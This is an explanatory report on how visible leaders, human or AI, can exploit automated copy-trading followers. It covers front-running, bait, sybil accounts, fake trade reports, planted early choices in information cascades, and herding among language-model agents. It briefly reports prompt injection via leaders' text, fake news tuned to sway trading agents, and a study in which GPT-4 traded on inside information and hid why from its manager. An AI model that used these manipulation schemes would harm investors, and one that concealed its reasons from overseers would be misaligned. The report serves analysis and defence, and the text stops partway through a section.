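# How a visible leader can exploit the AI agents that copy it

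## How copying is automated and how a leader can profit from it

In copy trading, software repeats one trader's trades in other people's accounts. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, describes it in *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025) as most common in foreign exchange, crypto-assets and other volatile products. Trades often open and close without the copying investor knowing about each one. Either the copied trader or the investor can be a machine. Regulators told IOSCO that some brokers already offer AI-based algorithms as the trader to copy. On the investor side, Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who hand their stock portfolios to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

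A leader is an account whose public actions others copy, and a follower is an account that copies it. In delegated imitation, software copies a leader on its owner's behalf, without a new decision each time. This can happen wherever a program can respond to a visible action, but the effects are easiest to measure in trading. A leader who knows how its followers' software works can effectively choose what their money will buy a few seconds later.

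### From a leaderboard to an order

Copying usually starts with a leaderboard, a public ranking of accounts, most often by past profit. Beside the rank, a platform may show a trader's open positions, recently closed trades and number of copiers. The follower's owner picks a leader and decides how much money to allot. It is harder to see how the leader made its profit. In *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, Peng (2026) studies accounts on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange with a public leaderboard. Peng observes that a follower sees a headline return and a rank but not the risks the leader is taking from moment to moment.

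The software then has to detect the leader's trades. A platform that holds both accounts can do this easily. Outsiders can do it too if the trades are on a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that anyone can read. Jia and Sun built such a system in *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) for Polymarket, a market where people bet on events by buying shares that pay out if the event happens. Their program uses Polymarket's profit leaderboards to list recently profitable wallets (accounts on the blockchain), then scans each new block of transactions to detect whether a listed wallet has opened, enlarged, reduced or closed a position.

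The copying system must next set the size of the follower's order. The most common rule is proportional. In an example from eToro's *CopyTrader Guide* (2026), written for the trading platform's American customers, a leader has $10,000, half in Microsoft and half in Bitcoin, and someone who puts $1,000 into copying that leader gets $500 of each. On later trades, eToro matches the share of equity, so when a leader commits 10 percent of its funds, eToro commits 10 percent of the follower's. Other systems scale the leader's trade itself. Simmer's *polymarket copytrading*, a file of instructions and code that lets an AI agent copy large Polymarket wallets, multiplies the leader's trade by a set fraction, up to a cap. Jia and Sun staked $1 each time, regardless of the leader's size.

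eToro copies trades without first notifying the customer or asking for approval. On ClawTrader, a platform for AI agents, when an agent posts a trade, it executes immediately for the agent's followers. Some programs impose conditions. The one Jia and Sun built copies a trade only within 300 seconds of the leader making it, and pays at most 5 cents a share more than the leader did. A follower that places plain market orders, as eToro does in the Microsoft and Bitcoin example, pays whatever sellers are asking.

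Most followers also copy the leader's sales. When an eToro leader sells everything, so does each copier, while Jia and Sun's program sells in proportion. Simmer's program copies only purchases, so the agent or its owner has to close the position another way. A stop rule may end the copying once losses reach a set level, but the default for eToro's American customers is 95 percent, which protects very little of their money.

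A leader may also be copying someone else. eToro lets some American users copy other copiers, so one purchase can pass down through several accounts whose owners never looked at it. This resembles an information cascade, in which each agent ignores its own evidence and follows those before it.

### Why people copy, and why copiers are predictable

Copying can be sensible because the leader may know more. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* identifies Polymarket wallets that bet on very few topics and won more than 75 percent of their long shots, meaning bets of over $2,500 at 35 cents a share or less. These wallets consistently bet first around major military events. The group's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* adds that large professional traders and automated wallets copy such bets. The bets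 are attractive to copy because a share bought at 35 cents breaks even, before fees, if it pays out 35 percent of the time, and the group had earlier found that more than half of the long shots on military and defence markets succeed.

Judging for oneself also takes time, and hiring someone to do it costs money. Regulators who responded to IOSCO listed saving time and money among the attractions of copy trading, which is usually cheaper than an adviser. Guan, in *Copy Trading and the Rise of the Shadow Intermediary*, adds distrust of established financial institutions and the wish to get in on opportunities that seem reserved for the rich. An owner with no private information and little spare time may well do better by copying than by guessing, if the leader really does know more and the follower's price is not much worse than the leader's.

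The owner no longer decides whether to make each trade. Guan points out that someone who hears a stock tip on social media must still buy the stock. Copying software removes this step. For that reason, the FCA's *Copy trading*, guidance from Britain's financial regulator, classes copying without manual input from the account holder as portfolio management. Guan objects that leaders generally escape the duties of a portfolio manager while exercising much the same control.

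Automation removes the second step, where a person might have hesitated, checked the price or not acted at all. Simmer publishes its sizing rule and says that its program checks for new trades every two seconds by default. A leader who knows a follower's fraction and cap can therefore calculate that follower's purchase before making its own. With human readers, the leader would have to guess how many would act, and when.

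Anyone who can trade ahead of a predictable order can profit from it. *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact* (2016) models an investor who has to sell a large holding while other traders, who have no need to trade, know that the sale is coming. The other traders sell short at the start and buy back at lower prices as the investor keeps selling, so they profit without any opinion about what the asset is worth.

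### Front-running, bait and steering

In ordinary front-running, a broker who holds a client's order trades first on the broker's own account (*Investigating Online Financial Misinformation and Its Consequences*, 2023). *Are Large Traders Harmed by Front-running HFTs?* (2022) treats this as predatory trading, which exploits another investor's need to trade, and credits Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) with the pioneering theory. A leader can front-run its followers in a similar way, by buying before they copy it in order to sell to them at the price their buying creates. The leader needs no leaked order because its own trade triggers theirs. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that buy a new meme coin (a cryptocurrency named after an internet joke) within about two seconds of its creation. Copying wallets then buy too,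 the price climbs, and the programs sell.

Bait is a public action that an account's owner takes only because others will copy it or react to it. In the simplest case that Luo and colleagues describe, the owner of a well-known wallet creates a coin, buys some of it in the same instant and sells as soon as a follower has bought. The owner has discovered nothing about the coin and created it to give followers something to copy.

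Steering means moving a group of followers towards an outcome the leader wants. Luo and colleagues give the example of programs that repeatedly buy and sell identical amounts of a coin, which keeps it on the front page of pump.fun, a site for launching meme coins. Other programs post excited comments about the coin, and together they draw a crowd of copiers to it. The three practices overlap, and a single scheme can involve all of them. For example, the wallet that made a coin as bait also bought it before its followers did.

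A follower can earn less than its leader even when the leader is honest. Luo and colleagues also describe an honest sequence in which a trader spots a promising coin and buys it, a follower buys one block later, other buyers push the price up, and the trader and then the follower sell at a profit. The follower makes less. The imitation penalty is the return a follower loses, relative to the leader, because it trades later. On pump.fun, the pricing formula guarantees that later buyers pay more as demand accumulates. In an ordinary market, the penalty is likely but not certain. Jia and Sun explain that a leader's purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the follower has to accept more expensive ones unless sellers post new offers in the meantime. Of their 20 purchases with real money, 13 cost more per share than the leader had paid, five cost about the same and two cost less, with a median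 gap of one cent. Twenty trades is a very small sample, and Jia and Sun caution against attributing the whole gap to delay.

Platform design can remove most of the price penalty for followers. eToro typically combines a leader's order with those of its copiers and fills them all at one average price. Where followers do get a worse price than the leader, it is not a sign of misconduct.

Heavy losses among followers don't prove that the leader exploited them either. Peng tracked 10,395 sizable Hyperliquid accounts for eleven months and found 2,621 that collapsed through their own trading losses on days when the market as a whole had not crashed. Each had fallen by more than 70 percent without a prompt recovery. Anyone copying those accounts would have lost badly, but the leaders lost too, whereas a leader who exploits followers gains from what they do.

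### A worked example

How much a leader can gain depends on price impact, the change in price caused by a trade itself. *Price Impact* (Bouchaud, 2009) sets out the simplest model, in which impact is linear (twice the shares move the price twice as far) and permanent (the price stays where the trade left it). Suppose a share costs $10 and each share bought or sold moves the price by $0.001. A leader buys 500 shares, and its followers copy it, buying 2,000 between them. The leader then sells, and the followers copy that too.

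| Step | Price before | Price after | Average price | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader buys 500 | $10.00 | $10.50 | $10.25 | Leader pays $5,125 |
| Followers buy 2,000 | $10.50 | $12.50 | $11.50 | Followers pay $23,000 |
| Leader sells 500 | $12.50 | $12.00 | $12.25 | Leader receives $6,125 |
| Followers sell 2,000 | $12.00 | $10.00 | $11.00 | Followers receive $22,000 |

The followers have lost $1,000 to the leader. The price is back at $10, and nobody has learned anything about what the share is worth.

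The general result takes a few lines. Write λ for the impact per share, L for the leader's shares, F for the followers' shares and P for the starting price. The leader's own buying lifts the price by λL, so its average cost is P + λL/2. The followers then lift the price by a further λF. When the leader sells, the price starts at P + λL + λF and falls by λL during the sale, for an average of P + λF + λL/2. Subtract the cost and λF is left on each of L shares:

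**leader's profit = λ × L × F**

The followers buy at an average of P + λL + λF/2 and sell at an average of P + λF/2, so they lose λL on each of F shares. Their total loss, λLF, equals the leader's gain. The leader earns $2 a share because the followers' 2,000 shares move the price by $2, while the followers lose 50 cents a share because the leader's 500 shares move it by that much. The leader makes nearly 20 percent. The followers lose about 4 percent of what they paid, which an owner could easily blame on bad luck.

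If F is zero, the profit is zero, so the $1,000 comes entirely from the followers' orders. This matters because some models of price impact let a lone trader make money just by buying and selling, and a gain in such a model would not show that the profit came from followers. Bouchaud notes that, when impact is permanent, only the linear form prevents this. *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (2026) finds the same for a family of models in which impact fades as a power of the time elapsed.

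The leader's profit also depends on selling before the followers. Software that waits to see the leader sell will always sell after it. If the followers sold first, they would get back their average of $11.50 a share, the leader would get back its $10.25, and nobody would gain or lose. Nobody would gain or lose either if the platform combined everyone's orders and filled them at one average price, since all 2,500 shares would be bought and sold at $11.25. A leader on such a platform would need a second account, outside the combined order, to trade ahead of its followers.

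The imitation penalty is a separate quantity. Suppose instead that the leader is honest and right, the share turns out to be worth $15, and everyone holds until the price gets there. The followers paid $11.50 a share and the leader paid $10.25, so trading later cost the followers $1.25 a share. They still make $3.50 a share, or $7,000 in all, so copying was a good decision, and the leader took nothing from them.

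### How far the formula holds

The formula assumes no fees, no outside traders, and followers who always copy and always exit last. If these assumptions are relaxed, the leader gains less but could still profit. A 1 percent fee on every trade, the rate on pump.fun, would take $112.50 from the leader's $1,000 gain and cost the followers another $450. If half of the followers' orders failed, the leader's gain would halve. Outsiders who think the share is worth $10 would sell at $12, and if they sold 500 shares while the followers were buying, the leader would keep $750. Other traders who foresee the followers' orders may also compete for the profit.

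Bouchaud stresses that real price impact is neither linear nor permanent. Trading firms that measure the impact of their own orders usually find that it grows roughly with the square root of order size, so doubling the followers' shares would increase their impact by about 41 percent, not 100. Impact also fades, which gives the leader a reason to sell soon. If half of all the impact in the example had faded before the sale, the leader would get $11.00 a share and keep $375.

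The size of λ matters most, and in a deep market it is tiny. *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (2016) used eToro data from a period when the platform's customers mostly traded currencies, and judged that individual traders were unlikely to move prices much in markets that turn over trillions of dollars a day. If λ were a thousand times smaller, the leader's $1,000 would become $1. This kind of exploitation is therefore better suited to thin markets, such as those for new meme coins, small stocks and obscure bets.

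The leader has some control over the other two terms. When followers size their orders as a fraction of the leader's, a bigger trade by the leader also makes F bigger. In the example, followers buy four shares for each one the leader buys, so a leader who doubled its purchase to 1,000 shares would draw in 4,000 and make $4,000, four times as much. Caps on followers' orders stop this growth. F also depends on the number of followers, which depends on the leader's place on the leaderboard. A leader that doubles its following by climbing the ranking can make $2,000 from the same 500 shares, without extra capital or better judgement. A higher rank therefore increases the temptation to exploit followers, apart from any payment the platform may offer for attracting them.

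The profit then goes on the leader's public record, where it looks like skill. Luo and colleagues describe how an attacker's well-timed sales strengthen the appearance of consistent profitability, which attracts more copiers. Followers who notice their own losses can leave, but new copiers see a ranking based on the leader's returns rather than the followers'. Some platform rules limit the terms in the formula. eToro may close a user to new copiers once the number of copiers or the amount of money copying that user reaches a certain level, which limits F, and it can bar thinly traded stocks from copying, which keeps λ small.

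## AI agents that copy other AI agents on public platforms

On some public platforms, AI agents can be both leaders and followers. AI-Trader, from HKUDS, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, is built for this. It began as a benchmark, described in *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that tested how well language models trade in live financial markets. HKUDS then turned it into a platform that any AI agent can join. By April 2026, the project's overview, HKUDS's *AI-Trader*, was advertising one-click copying of top performers. The platform's plugins use the name ClawTrader, apparently another name for the same service.

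### How an agent joins AI-Trader and copies

The owner sends the agent a one-line message telling it to read an instruction file and register. The agent installs the software it needs, opens its own account with a name, an email address and a password, and receives $100,000 in simulated cash. HKUDS also tells agents to check every 30 to 60 seconds for notifications, including those about new followers.

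Agents post their trades to attract followers, and other agents can search for leaders by return, win rate or number of subscribers. According to HKUDS's *AI-Trader Copy Trading Skill*, the instruction file for followers, a follower's account copies the leader whenever the leader opens, changes or closes a position. The ratio is fixed at 1:1, so a follower cannot yet copy on a smaller scale.

AI-Trader rewards leaders with points, each of which buys $1,000 of simulated cash. An agent earns 10 points for each trade it publishes and one more for each follower that copies the trade. If 25 followers copied a trade, the leader would earn 35 points, worth $35,000, even if the trade lost money. The platform lists each agent's total profit in dollars, and an agent with more cash can make a larger dollar profit from the same percentage return. Having followers may therefore help an agent look more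 successful and attract more followers.

### What a leader on AI-Trader could exploit

According to HKUDS's *AI-Trader Trade Sync Skill*, the file for leaders, a leader can request a list of its followers that gives each one's ID, number of copied positions, total profit and joining date. The platform also returns the follower count each time the leader posts a trade. If 1:1 means that each follower buys one share for every share the leader buys, a leader with 25 followers can expect its purchase of 100 shares to lead them to buy 2,500 in total, as long as they have the cash. The leader can therefore work out F, the followers' shares in the formula λLF, before it trades.

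This knowledge is worth little inside the simulation because simulated orders do not move real prices, so λ is zero and a leader earns nothing by front-running its followers. If owners connected the copied trades to brokerage accounts, a leader could front-run them with its own real money.

A dishonest leader may not need to trade. AI-Trader accepts reports of trades made elsewhere, such as on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the leader supplies the time and price. The platform records the price as given and does not verify that the market was open. HKUDS asks for the actual figures, but its instructions describe no check against a broker's records. If no such check exists, an agent could wait for a price to rise, then report that it had bought earlier, creating a record of profits it never made. It could also invent a trade to get followers to copy it, without risking any money itself.

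Follower numbers could be just as easy to fake. Because agents register themselves, one owner could create dozens and have them all follow the same leader. These would be sybil accounts, which look independent but are secretly controlled by one party. They would raise the subscriber count that real followers see, and each would earn the leader a point whenever it copied a trade. The instructions mention no identity check or limit on accounts per owner, though the platform may have one.

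The best protection for now is that the money is simulated. HKUDS also provides sample code that asks the owner to confirm before an agent follows a leader, unless the owner has turned on automatic following. The check covers the choice of leader but not each later trade. A security review on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent software, judged the user controls inadequate. ClawHub's *Ai Trader* advises owners to require explicit approval before an agent registers, posts a trade, follows anyone or starts copying.

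A leader can also influence followers through what it writes. skills.sh, a directory of agent software, warns that text from leaders reaches the follower's model as untrusted input. This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat as information. False information can also influence agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it based on how trading agents reacted. Of the fake items, 69 percent reached an agent's decision and 26.7 percent changed its trade. The experiment did not involve AI-Trader, but a leader there can likewise send text to its followers and see how many positions they copy.

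It is unclear how many agents copy others on AI-Trader. The copy-trading file from HKUDS had one weekly install on skills.sh, but agents can also fetch the file directly from AI-Trader, so the true number is probably higher. At the time, the project had about 11,900 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Users can star a project to bookmark it, so the count reflects interest in the project rather than use of its copying system.

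### Alpha Arena and Agentic Trader

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 launched Alpha Arena, a contest with a public leaderboard in which six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid without human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. The models could trade perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date, which let them bet on six cryptocurrencies rising or falling and take positions much larger than their deposits. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and the state of its account, then chose to buy, sell, hold or close. All had the same instructions, no news, and the goal of making as much profit as possible.

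The ranking changed greatly over the season, which lasted just over two weeks. Blockworks recorded the balances after about two and a half days, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances from 3 November.

| Model | After 2.5 days | At the end | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $13,553 | $10,489 | −23% |
| Grok 4 | $13,085 | $4,208 | −68% |
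| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $12,347 | $5,799 | −53% |
| Qwen3-Max | $10,716 | $12,231 | +14% |
| GPT-5 | $7,189 | $4,126 | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $6,708 | $5,445 | −19% |

Someone who split their money equally between the top three at the earlier date, and matched their returns from then on, would have lost about 48 percent. Only Qwen, then in fourth place, made money over the rest of the season. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* showed DeepSeek up 46 percent at another point, but DeepSeek ended the season with a gain of about 5 percent. Accounts of the final balances differ a little. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63 percent, while ForkLog's figures imply 59 percent. The leaders lost money too, so a copier's losses here would not suggest exploitation.

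Nof1 had warned that early success might be luck and that one short season could not identify the best model. A rival contest, RockAlpha, also had a short-lived leader in early November, when ByteDance's Seed model was ahead with a return of 7.09 percent (Caixin Global, 2025).

Alpha Arena's next season, Season 1.5, began on 19 November 2025 and switched to trading American shares. Outsiders could bet on its leaderboard. Struct lists a market on whether Grok 4 would win, in which 199 traders had exchanged about $31,000. Such bets are another possible motive for interfering with a public account, because someone who made a model lose money might profit when it fell in the ranking. There is no sign that anyone tried to do this.

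In July 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school published *Testing AI in the Real World*, which reports the results of Agentic Trader, its test of language models as independent traders in live foreign exchange markets. Alibaba's Qwen made the highest profit, and Alibaba's model had also won the first season of Alpha Arena. But studies that Ren and colleagues review suggest that running on Qwen isn't enough to make an agent worth copying. In one study, an agent's design affected its profit more than its model did, and in another, the rankings of models changed from quarter to quarter.

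Agentic Trader tested models as traders but not as leaders with followers. A leader would have had little to gain from followers anyway, because the currency market is so deep.

### Copying the contest models and trading against them

Anyone could check the Alpha Arena models' trades on Hyperliquid because their account addresses were public. Nof1 also displayed the prompts it sent the models, which listed the planned exits from each open position. On 19 October, for example, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000. It planned to take its profit at $111,000 and had a stop-loss, a price at which it would sell to limit its losses, at $106,361. Nof1's system consulted Claude 443 times over nearly 16 hours, and Claude held the position each time. The account sold automatically when bitcoin reached the target, so anyone who had read the plan could have known roughly what price it would sell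 at.

blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* reported that people could copy the models through services such as Coinpilot. Coinpilot also has a skill, a set of instructions for an AI agent, for finding top Hyperliquid traders and mirroring them in real time. An AI agent can therefore copy an account run by another AI with real money, though it is unclear how often this has happened.

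The skill's instructions allow its use only when the owner has explicitly asked for it. It also needs the private keys to the owner's wallet, and anyone who obtained those keys would control the money. Nof1 ran a contest and offered no copying service, so copiers had to rely on Coinpilot's controls or their own.

The contest models could not easily exploit their copiers. Nof1 gave them prices and information about their own accounts, but not the number or size of the accounts copying them. The models also traded widely held cryptocurrencies, where a few thousand dollars of extra buying would hardly move the price. A copier could still lose a lot by copying a bad trade.

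An outsider could have used the same public information to trade against the models. Nof1 refers to "real counterparties trying to outsmart them", but this describes live markets in general and doesn't show that anyone targeted these accounts. The potential gain was small. Claude's bitcoin position was about one forty-thousandth of the outstanding bitcoin contracts on Hyperliquid. To trigger its stop-loss, someone would have had to push bitcoin down by about 1.5 percent, which would almost certainly have cost far more than they could have made from Claude's sale. Copiers with the same stop-loss would have increased the possible profit, but the attempt would have been worthwhile only if they had a great deal of money between them.

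### How AI traders respond to rankings

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two large groups of AI traders that the researchers' own laboratory built. In the first, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and the same language model ran every account and could choose among 12 meme coins for 21 days. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a coin called FEET within a single hour, at a peak rate of 441 purchases a minute. Of the 908 accounts that bought on launch day, 82 still held the coin when the researchers measured the results, and 89 percent of those were losing money.

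Many of the accounts could have reached the same conclusion without copying one another, because they shared a model and a list of coins and each made a decision about every five minutes. Experiments on herding among language models are better suited to distinguishing copying from independent agreement. The difference would hardly have mattered to someone who already held FEET, because many similar agents buying at once raise the price whether or not they are watching each other.

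The second group provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. These agents traded on Hyperliquid at live prices, mostly with simulated money. They saw a list of the three assets that had gained most, the three that had lost most and the three with the highest trading volume. The agents chose the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not, although assets on either side of the cutoff were in much the same market state. Barton and colleagues conclude that the display itself caused the difference.

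This ranking was of assets, not traders, but a trader might still use it to steer a group of agents. The trader could push a thinly traded asset from fourth place to third, then sell it to the agents as they buy. This would be profitable only if the agents' buying raised the price enough to cover the cost of the push. Barton and colleagues describe no such attempt, and simulated purchases would not have moved the price.

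Past results were a poor guide to which agent to copy. Barton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.018, practically zero, between agents' ranks in one period and their ranks in the next. An owner who copied the top agent from the first period would have done no better, on average, than one who picked an agent at random. The researchers also gave three leading language models the same 416 market situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, so in these conditions the model behind an agent gave followers little reason to choose it.

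### Fake popularity in a marketplace for agent software

Rankings also influence agents and their owners when they choose software. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant whose users share thousands of skills through ClawHub. A skill contains written instructions and sometimes scripts, which can steal a user's cryptocurrency (Willison, 2026). Most people can't inspect every skill they might want, so they may be tempted to treat a high download count as a recommendation.

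In early 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" to show why it is unsafe to trust a skill's popularity. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?*, warns that anyone can easily inflate download counts. SecureClaw's *What would Elon do* later listed 4,501 downloads but only three installs, for a version that O'Reilly had made harmless. Those figures do not show how high the skill ranked at its peak, or how many people or agents ran the original.

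The fake downloads are bait, since their only purpose is to make others download the skill. Something similar could happen on AI-Trader if an owner created sybil accounts to raise a leader's subscriber count. A skill's publisher can see the public download count and perhaps anything the skill sends back. The publisher could gain much more than a trading leader, because a malicious skill can run code on the user's computer, while a trading leader profits only from its followers' trades.

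ClawHub has safeguards against this. Its page for *Musk Style Generator*, a skill by huajianjiu, warns that security checks found suspicious patterns, and lists installs separately from downloads. Rotifer later examined ClawHub's 50 most downloaded skills and found that 17 were labelled "suspicious". The skills that had ranked first and third, with about 311,000 and 171,000 downloads, had also been labelled suspicious and were no longer available through ClawHub's download service. The labels are not a complete defence, since one skill that Rotifer graded D was marked as acceptable, while some that it graded A were marked as suspicious.

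### Whether an AI leader has exploited AI followers

There is no known case of an AI leader deliberately exploiting AI agents that copied it. O'Reilly's demonstration was deliberate, but a person planned it. The closest evidence about an AI comes from a simulation by David Byrd that Ren and colleagues describe. A trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social feed. The trading program learned by trial and error to manipulate a second program that traded on the mood of the posts, which raised the first program's profit by about 50 percent. The second program reacted to messages and did not copy trades, so the simulation shows that an AI can learn to manipulate another program through posts, but not that AI leaders already do so on public platforms.

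If a leader exploited the agents that copy it, its explanations might not reveal this. Ren and colleagues review an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and was given inside information. It traded on the information most of the time, and when it did, it usually hid the reason from its manager. The notes that a leader attaches to its trades on AI-Trader are therefore weak evidence of why it made them.

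The lack of a documented case is not strong evidence that exploitation has never happened. Ren and colleagues found few studies of AI agents trading together in live markets, and point out that one firm's records cannot show whether agents are manipulating prices. An investigator would need to compare the leader's trades on every account it controls, including any outside the platform, with the times and prices of its followers' trades.

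## Language models that can see what earlier agents chose

On a live platform, it is hard to tell whether agents are copying one another or reaching the same conclusion separately, as the rush to buy FEET showed. Researchers can separate the two explanations with an experiment in which they show some agents what earlier agents chose, hide this from others, and compare the results. They can also show agents false earlier choices, as a leader might to steer its followers.

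### How a cascade starts

The theory of information cascades dates from 1992, when Banerjee published one version and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch another. Poojary and Berry (2020) use a simple form of it in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*. Agents decide in turn whether to buy an item that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent has a private signal about the item that is right, say, 70 percent of the time. It also sees what all the earlier agents chose, but not their signals. It buys if the combined evidence suggests that the item is good, declines if it suggests that the item is bad, and follows its own signal if the evidence is balanced.

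The first agent has only its own signal to go on. If it buys, the second agent can infer that the first had a favourable signal. If the second agent's own signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out, so it follows its own and declines. The third agent, like the first, then has only its own signal to go on.

If the second agent also buys, the third can infer that both received favourable signals. Even if its own signal is unfavourable, the item still has a 70 percent chance of being good, so the third agent buys. It would have bought whatever its signal was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its purchase. The fourth agent therefore faces the same choice as the third and also buys, as does every agent after it.

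A cascade thus starts as soon as one option leads by two. Suppose the item is bad, so that an agent following its own signal buys with probability 0.3 and declines with probability 0.7. Now take the agents in pairs. Both buy with probability 0.09, which starts a wrong cascade, and both decline with probability 0.49, which starts a correct one. Otherwise they split, the lead returns to zero, and the next pair begins again. This gives:

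**probability of a wrong cascade = 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5 percent**

An agent deciding alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, and watching others lowers that rate. But adding more agents hardly lowers it further, because 82 percent of runs settle within the first four choices, and later agents then ignore their own evidence. A majority vote among 101 agents who had each decided alone would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times, which is a reason to have each agent judge for itself before it looks at what others chose.

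In the model, the item's price is fixed. In a market, early purchases push up the price, and at a high enough price an agent with an unfavourable signal would decline despite those purchases. Cascades should therefore form more easily where copying doesn't raise the price, as with downloads, recommendations and subscriptions to a leader.

### Planting the first choices

If someone who wants to promote a bad item secretly makes the first two purchases, the third agent infers two favourable signals that never existed and buys. Every later agent does the same, however bad the item is. This raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5 percent to 100 percent. The manipulator pays for two purchases no matter how many agents follow, and gets most of that money back if they are also the seller.

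Even one planted purchase raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5 percent to about 41 percent. The next agent has a 30 percent chance of getting a misleading signal, which would complete the lead of two. If its signal is correct, it declines, and the chance returns to 15.5 percent. In this model, a manipulator has to plant purchases before a cascade begins, because agents know that choices made during a cascade carry no information.

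Software that automatically copies a leader is easier to mislead than the agents in the model. It has no evidence of its own to weigh against the leader's, so a single planted choice is enough to mislead it.

Poojary and Berry's own question is what happens when agents know that some of the others are fake. In their version, a known share of agents, ε, always appears to buy, and these fakes arrive at random. The other agents respond by giving each purchase less weight. A refusal keeps its full weight, because a fake agent never refuses. If p is the probability that a private signal is right, the weight of a purchase relative to a refusal is:

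**η = log[(p + (1 − p)ε) / ((1 − p) + pε)] / log[p / (1 − p)]**

η is 1 when no agents are fake. It is about 0.8 when one agent in ten is fake and signals are right 70 percent of the time.

A small share of fakes makes the outcome they want less likely. With signals that are right 70 percent of the time, Poojary and Berry's formulas put the chance that a bad item catches on at 15.5 percent when there are no fakes and about 13.8 percent when there is a very small share of them. The chance that a good item catches on falls from 84.5 percent to about 75 percent. Because a purchase might be fake, it counts for slightly less than a refusal, so the two no longer cancel out. After one of each, a single further refusal starts a cascade against the item, where it would otherwise take two.

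A larger share of fake agents helps a bad item catch on, but unevenly. When just under 31 percent of agents are fake, a bad item catches on about 37 percent of the time. Just above that level, agents require three purchases in a row instead of two, and the chance drops to about 21 percent. Even if nearly every agent were fake, the chance would be only about 34 percent. Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, adds a second kind of fake agent that always refuses to buy, and finds that more of these generally means fewer cascades in favour of a bad item, so manipulators with opposite aims can partly cancel each other out.

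A manipulator thus does far better with two purchases that nobody suspects than with many fakes that everyone allows for. Followers on a real platform are closer to the first case, because an agent that sees a skill's download count or a leader's subscriber count usually has no estimate of how many are fake. A real manipulator can also choose when to act, whereas the fakes in these models arrive at random.

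### What false popularity does to people

The best-known experiment on popularity with human participants is Music Lab. Salganik, Dodds and Watts describe it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

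The researchers divided the second group into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, each with its own download counts starting from zero. Different songs did well in different worlds, which suggests that quality alone did not decide success. The gap between hits and flops was also wider than among people who chose alone. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

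Those counts were accurate, but Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed people false ones. They inverted the ranking, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real as new participants followed it, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. The drop in downloads would matter to a leader, because followers who are steered towards things they don't like may do less.

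Later work suggests why good songs could recover from a false ranking. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that popularity affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song once they had tried it.

It may also be easier to make something look good than to make it look bad. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who took more than 100,000 comments on a website and gave a random selection of them a single fake vote. Readers were more likely to vote up a comment that started with a fake up-vote. A fake down-vote attracted further down-votes, but it also attracted up-votes that more than offset them.

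### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reported a version of Music Lab in which every participant was a language model. The study tested 13 models, using 168,480 agents in all. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. A music generator wrote 48 new songs, so no model could have learned in training which ones were popular. The agents read the lyrics but heard no music.

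Each agent saw the 48 titles and picked exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one to others. For every model there were 17 separate worlds:

- **Independent:** one world of 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order and no recommendation counts.
- **Weak influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The order of titles was still random.
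- **Strong influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

The independent world shows which songs a model favours without influence from other agents. Hashemi and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a group had moved from those preferences. The measure multiplies each song's share of recommendations in the influenced world by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to its share in the independent world, then adds up the results. The total is zero if the shares are the same in both worlds. If agents deciding alone split evenly between two songs, a 60–40 split under influence gives a divergence of 0.02, and a 90–10 split gives 0.37.

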